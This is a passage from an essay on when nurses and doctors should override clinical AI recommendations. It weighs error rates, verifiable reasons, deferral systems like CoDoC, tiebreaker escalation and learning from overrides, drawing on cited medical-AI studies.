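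A company can truthfully advertise its software as 99% accurate, and a nurse can still be right to refuse its advice for a patient on dialysis. A manager who cites the 99% in an argument about that patient is using the wrong number, because it measures accuracy across all patients, not just those on dialysis.

Every patient belongs to many groups, though, and a clinician could always find one that makes the software look bad. The group should be defined by something that plausibly changes the treatment's effect, as kidney failure does with fluids. It also has to be large enough for reviewers to estimate the software's error rate. If they check 20 dialysis patients and find no errors, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, so most hospitals would need to pool their records with other hospitals.

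### Reasons that someone can check

A stated reason helps separate strong refusals from weak ones. Suppose the better software is wrong 1% of the time, and the nurse gives a specific fact that a colleague confirms in half of the correct refusals but only a tenth of the mistaken ones. A refusal is then 38% likely to be right with a confirmed fact and 6% likely without one. If a refusal must be at least 10% likely to be right to prevail, only the one with a confirmed fact should, although both come from the same nurse. The other may still justify a pause.

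The fact has to be something the software hasn't already taken into account. If the software has the patient's dialysis records and recommends fluids anyway, pointing to the catheter adds little. The hospital also shouldn't count the catheter twice by using the higher error rate for dialysis patients and then treating the catheter as further evidence.

Confirming the fact behind a refusal is as important as stating it. If clinicians learn that any stated reason will be accepted, they will give one, much as doctors pick a meaningless reason to get past an allergy alert. A colleague can check a catheter in seconds, but needs more knowledge to judge whether it makes the treatment dangerous.

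### How realistic the numbers are

I chose the values of *d* and *f* above for illustration, and they are probably too favourable to the clinician. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten sets of experiments in which people made yes-or-no judgments with and without AI advice. The AI was right 77% of the time. In 13% of cases the AI was wrong and the person was initially right, and people kept their correct answer in 80% of those. In 21% of cases the AI was right and the person was initially wrong, and people accepted the correction in only 34% of those.

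These figures imply that people rejected about 45% of wrong AI answers and 18% of right ones, and that about 43% of their rejections were correct. Very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment described earlier had almost the same rates. At these rates, *d* ÷ *f* is about 2.5 instead of 12, so a refusal would be about 22% likely to be right if the software were wrong 10% of the time, and 2.5% if it were wrong 1% of the time. Only four of the ten sets were medical, and all four used images or video, so nobody could examine a patient.

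The German study suggests that clinicians can do better on *f*. Of the examinations that were tagged normal and had no confirmed cancer, radiologists sent about 5% to a conference, a share that happens to match the invented figure. The study's *d* is unknown because cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed have not yet been counted.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) examined warnings that clinicians left in place. Software gave each visit a green, yellow or red response. Physicians who reviewed the visits found a diagnostic error in 46.2% of those where the final response on diagnosis was red, and in 20.5% where it was green. When clinicians left a red warning in place, then, reviewers found no error in the diagnosis slightly more than half the time.

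Both *d* and *f* change during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity (the share of healthy women they correctly cleared) fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. If tiredness doubled the nurse's *f* from 5% to 10%, the chance that the refusal was right would fall from 57% to 40%. The hospital also influences *d*, because clinicians will stop fewer errors if they lack any of the four conditions that Duke Health lists, such as time or knowledge of the system.

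### Deciding in advance who decides

Some researchers would avoid many of these disagreements by having software assign each case to either the AI or the clinician. The basic rule is to give the clinician any case they are at least as likely as the AI to get right.

Google's CoDoC is an early example. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, explain that it learns from a few hundred past cases, using three facts about each:

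- the AI's score, from 0 (certain that there is no disease) to 1 (certain that there is)
- the clinician's reading of the image
- whether the patient really had the disease

CoDoC identifies the scores at which the AI has been more accurate than clinicians. It accepts the AI's reading when the score is very low or very high, and passes the case to a clinician when the score is in between. On a set of British mammograms, it reduced false alarms by 25% without missing any more cancers. In simulations, it reduced the number of cases clinicians had to read by two thirds. These results all came from old records, and nobody tested CoDoC on patients in a clinic.

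The order of the readings can matter too. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* compared ways of finding signs of acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung injury, on chest X-rays. Readings were correct 86.9% of the time when the AI read first and passed uncertain cases to a physician, 82.4% when the physician read first and passed uncertain cases to the AI, and 84.7% when the AI read alone. The plausible ranges for all three figures overlap.

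Most later research has used simulated clinicians, but *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used real radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays. The basic method, which chose between the AI and the radiologist for each case, was correct 92.0% of the time, no better than the AI alone. Accuracy rose to 97.5% when the system could also send a case to a radiologist together with the AI's advice. This version sent 38% of cases to a radiologist, with or without that advice.

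The best version in the study needed only the condition the reader was looking for as input, and adding the images didn't improve it. That fits the argument for using error rates specific to the case, but the gain is surprisingly large for so little information. Sun and colleagues also had to combine the readings of up to ten radiologists into one imaginary reader, so I want to see the result repeated with individual doctors.

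Other systems are meant to help the clinician who receives the case. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes one that uses a language model to pass uncertain cases to the clinician with the main reasons for and against a diagnosis. Mou and colleagues' system tracks whether a clinician's recent decisions were right and sends them fewer cases when their accuracy drops. It did better than the standard method, but the test used simulated experts.

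There is good reason to divide work this way. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) summarises a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists often overrode confident AI predictions with their own less accurate judgments, even though they knew the AI's probabilities were reliable. Agarwal and colleagues recommended giving many cases entirely to the AI or entirely to a radiologist.

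But a rule based on the AI's confidence can't protect a patient when the AI is confidently wrong. The pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low risk might have done so with high confidence, and a rule like CoDoC's would then have accepted its answer unless enough past cases had shown the mistake. Hart's patient had a similar problem, because a sepsis score may not show that fluids are dangerous for her. These rules can reduce routine disagreements, but they don't replace a clinician who can interrupt when the rule has sent the case to the software.

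### Matching scrutiny to performance

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu doubt that doctors are especially likely to be misled by machines. They would have hospitals check a system closely while its error rate is high or unknown, and less closely once it has proved reliable at a particular task.

Showing that errors are rare takes a large sample. Utah lets a group of medicines in its prescription pilot advance after 250 refills. Even if reviewers found no errors in all 250, the true error rate could be about 1.2%, or 12 wrong renewals in every 1,000. To show that errors are rarer than 1 in 1,000, reviewers would need about 3,000 cases without an error.

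Reviewing disagreements is the easiest way to look for errors, but to estimate *d*, a hospital must also review a random sample of accepted recommendations. Reviewers should decide what the patient needed before they learn which answer came from the software.

Hospitals would misjudge good nurses if they rated them individually in the same way. With the better software, only 11% of even a very good nurse's refusals are correct. If each such nurse refused ten times a year, nearly a third would have no correct refusals that year. If managers mistook this for poor judgment, nurses would soon learn to stop refusing.

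### When another person breaks the tie

Berger and colleagues tested a simple form of escalation. A person and an AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's advice. The researchers simulated this with existing judgments. In all ten sets of experiments, it was more accurate than letting one person decide after seeing the AI's advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. It needed a second person in 20% to 49% of cases.

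Compared with people who saw the AI's advice, the second person, who acted as a tiebreaker, sided with the AI much more often when it was right but was worse at stopping its mistakes. People who saw the advice rejected 80% of the wrong answers they had initially disagreed with, while the tiebreaker rejected only 47%. Human judgments tended to resemble the AI's when the AI was wrong. The next table applies the study's rates to 100 cases, counting only those where the first person and the AI disagreed.

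| | First person decides after seeing the AI's advice | Second person breaks the tie |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI answers accepted | 2.6 | 6.9 |
| Right AI answers rejected | 13.9 | 6.1 |
| All errors | 16.5 | 13.0 |

The tiebreaker makes fewer errors in total than letting the first person's refusal stand, but it accepts more than twice as many wrong AI answers. If the same rates applied to treatments, the tiebreaker would do less harm only if carrying out a wrong recommendation were less than about 1.8 times as bad as withholding a right one. If it were nine times as bad, it would be better to let the first refusal stand. Escalation is therefore better suited to disputes over sepsis treatment than to disputes over a drug that could kill the patient and can safely wait.

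A more skilled tiebreaker would change these figures. The method beat AI advice by 17 percentage points when the first person was in the least accurate third and the second was in the most accurate third. Berger and colleagues suggest making senior doctors the second person, so that they are needed only when a junior colleague and the AI disagree. At the bedside, the senior doctor can also examine the patient and ask the nurse for the facts, preferably after forming an initial opinion. Hospitals that already let staff halt care over a safety concern have someone they can send to the bedside.

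The German screening software builds in a pause without requiring a second person. The radiologist first reads the examination without help. If the radiologist finds nothing suspicious but the software rates the examination highly suspicious, it marks the area and prompts the radiologist to look again. Radiologists saw this prompt 2,233 times. They changed their minds 1,077 times, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, and rejected the prompt the other 1,156 times. Eisemann and colleagues won't know how often those rejections were right until they have followed the women for two to three years. The extra reading time was small, typically 99 seconds for examinations the software rated highly suspicious compared with 30 seconds for those it left untagged. In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig and colleagues (2022) had first tested the design on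 past examinations.

### Learning from refusals

A refusal can also improve later recommendations. Singh and colleagues propose training software on clinicians' overrides, the way companies train chatbots on which of two answers people prefer. The software would learn most when a clinician modifies a recommendation, such as by halving a dose, because the change shows both that the original was nearly right and how to improve it.

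The software would get worse if it treated every override as evidence against the recommendation. In Singh and colleagues' example of a heart failure drug that guidelines recommend, experienced doctors override the recommendation 15% of the time and inexperienced nurse practitioners 80%. Software that followed the majority might stop recommending the drug, and patients would lose a useful treatment. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias.

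Singh and colleagues' remedy is to give more weight to clinicians who are skilled at the task. The software estimates that skill partly from how well its current model predicts the clinician's decisions. I think this is the weakest part of the proposal. A nurse who correctly refuses advice that the software wrongly rates as sound will be hard for the model to predict, so the software may rate that nurse as less skilled and give the refusal less weight. The researchers recognise that the method is circular and would check the trained model against patient outcomes. That check is difficult because patients whose clinicians refuse a treatment often differ from those whose clinicians accept it.

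The software can also learn clinicians' mistakes. If the most skilled doctors all underuse a treatment, giving their decisions more weight will spread the habit faster. If doctors dismiss recommendations more readily for minority patients, the software may learn to recommend less treatment for those patients. Once it stops making a recommendation, nobody can accept or override it, so the mistake produces no further evidence. The override rate would fall, and the hospital might take that as a sign of success.

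Singh and colleagues propose guarding against this by occasionally testing recommendations the software has stopped making and by comparing its advice with guidelines. They developed the framework from one company's work with patients and have not yet reported whether it works as they predict.

A hospital can learn from refusals without retraining the software automatically. If a nurse refuses to give fluids because the patient has a dialysis catheter, someone can check how the protocol has worked for other dialysis patients and add an exception if it has harmed them. People would see the proposed change and could object before it affected the next patient.
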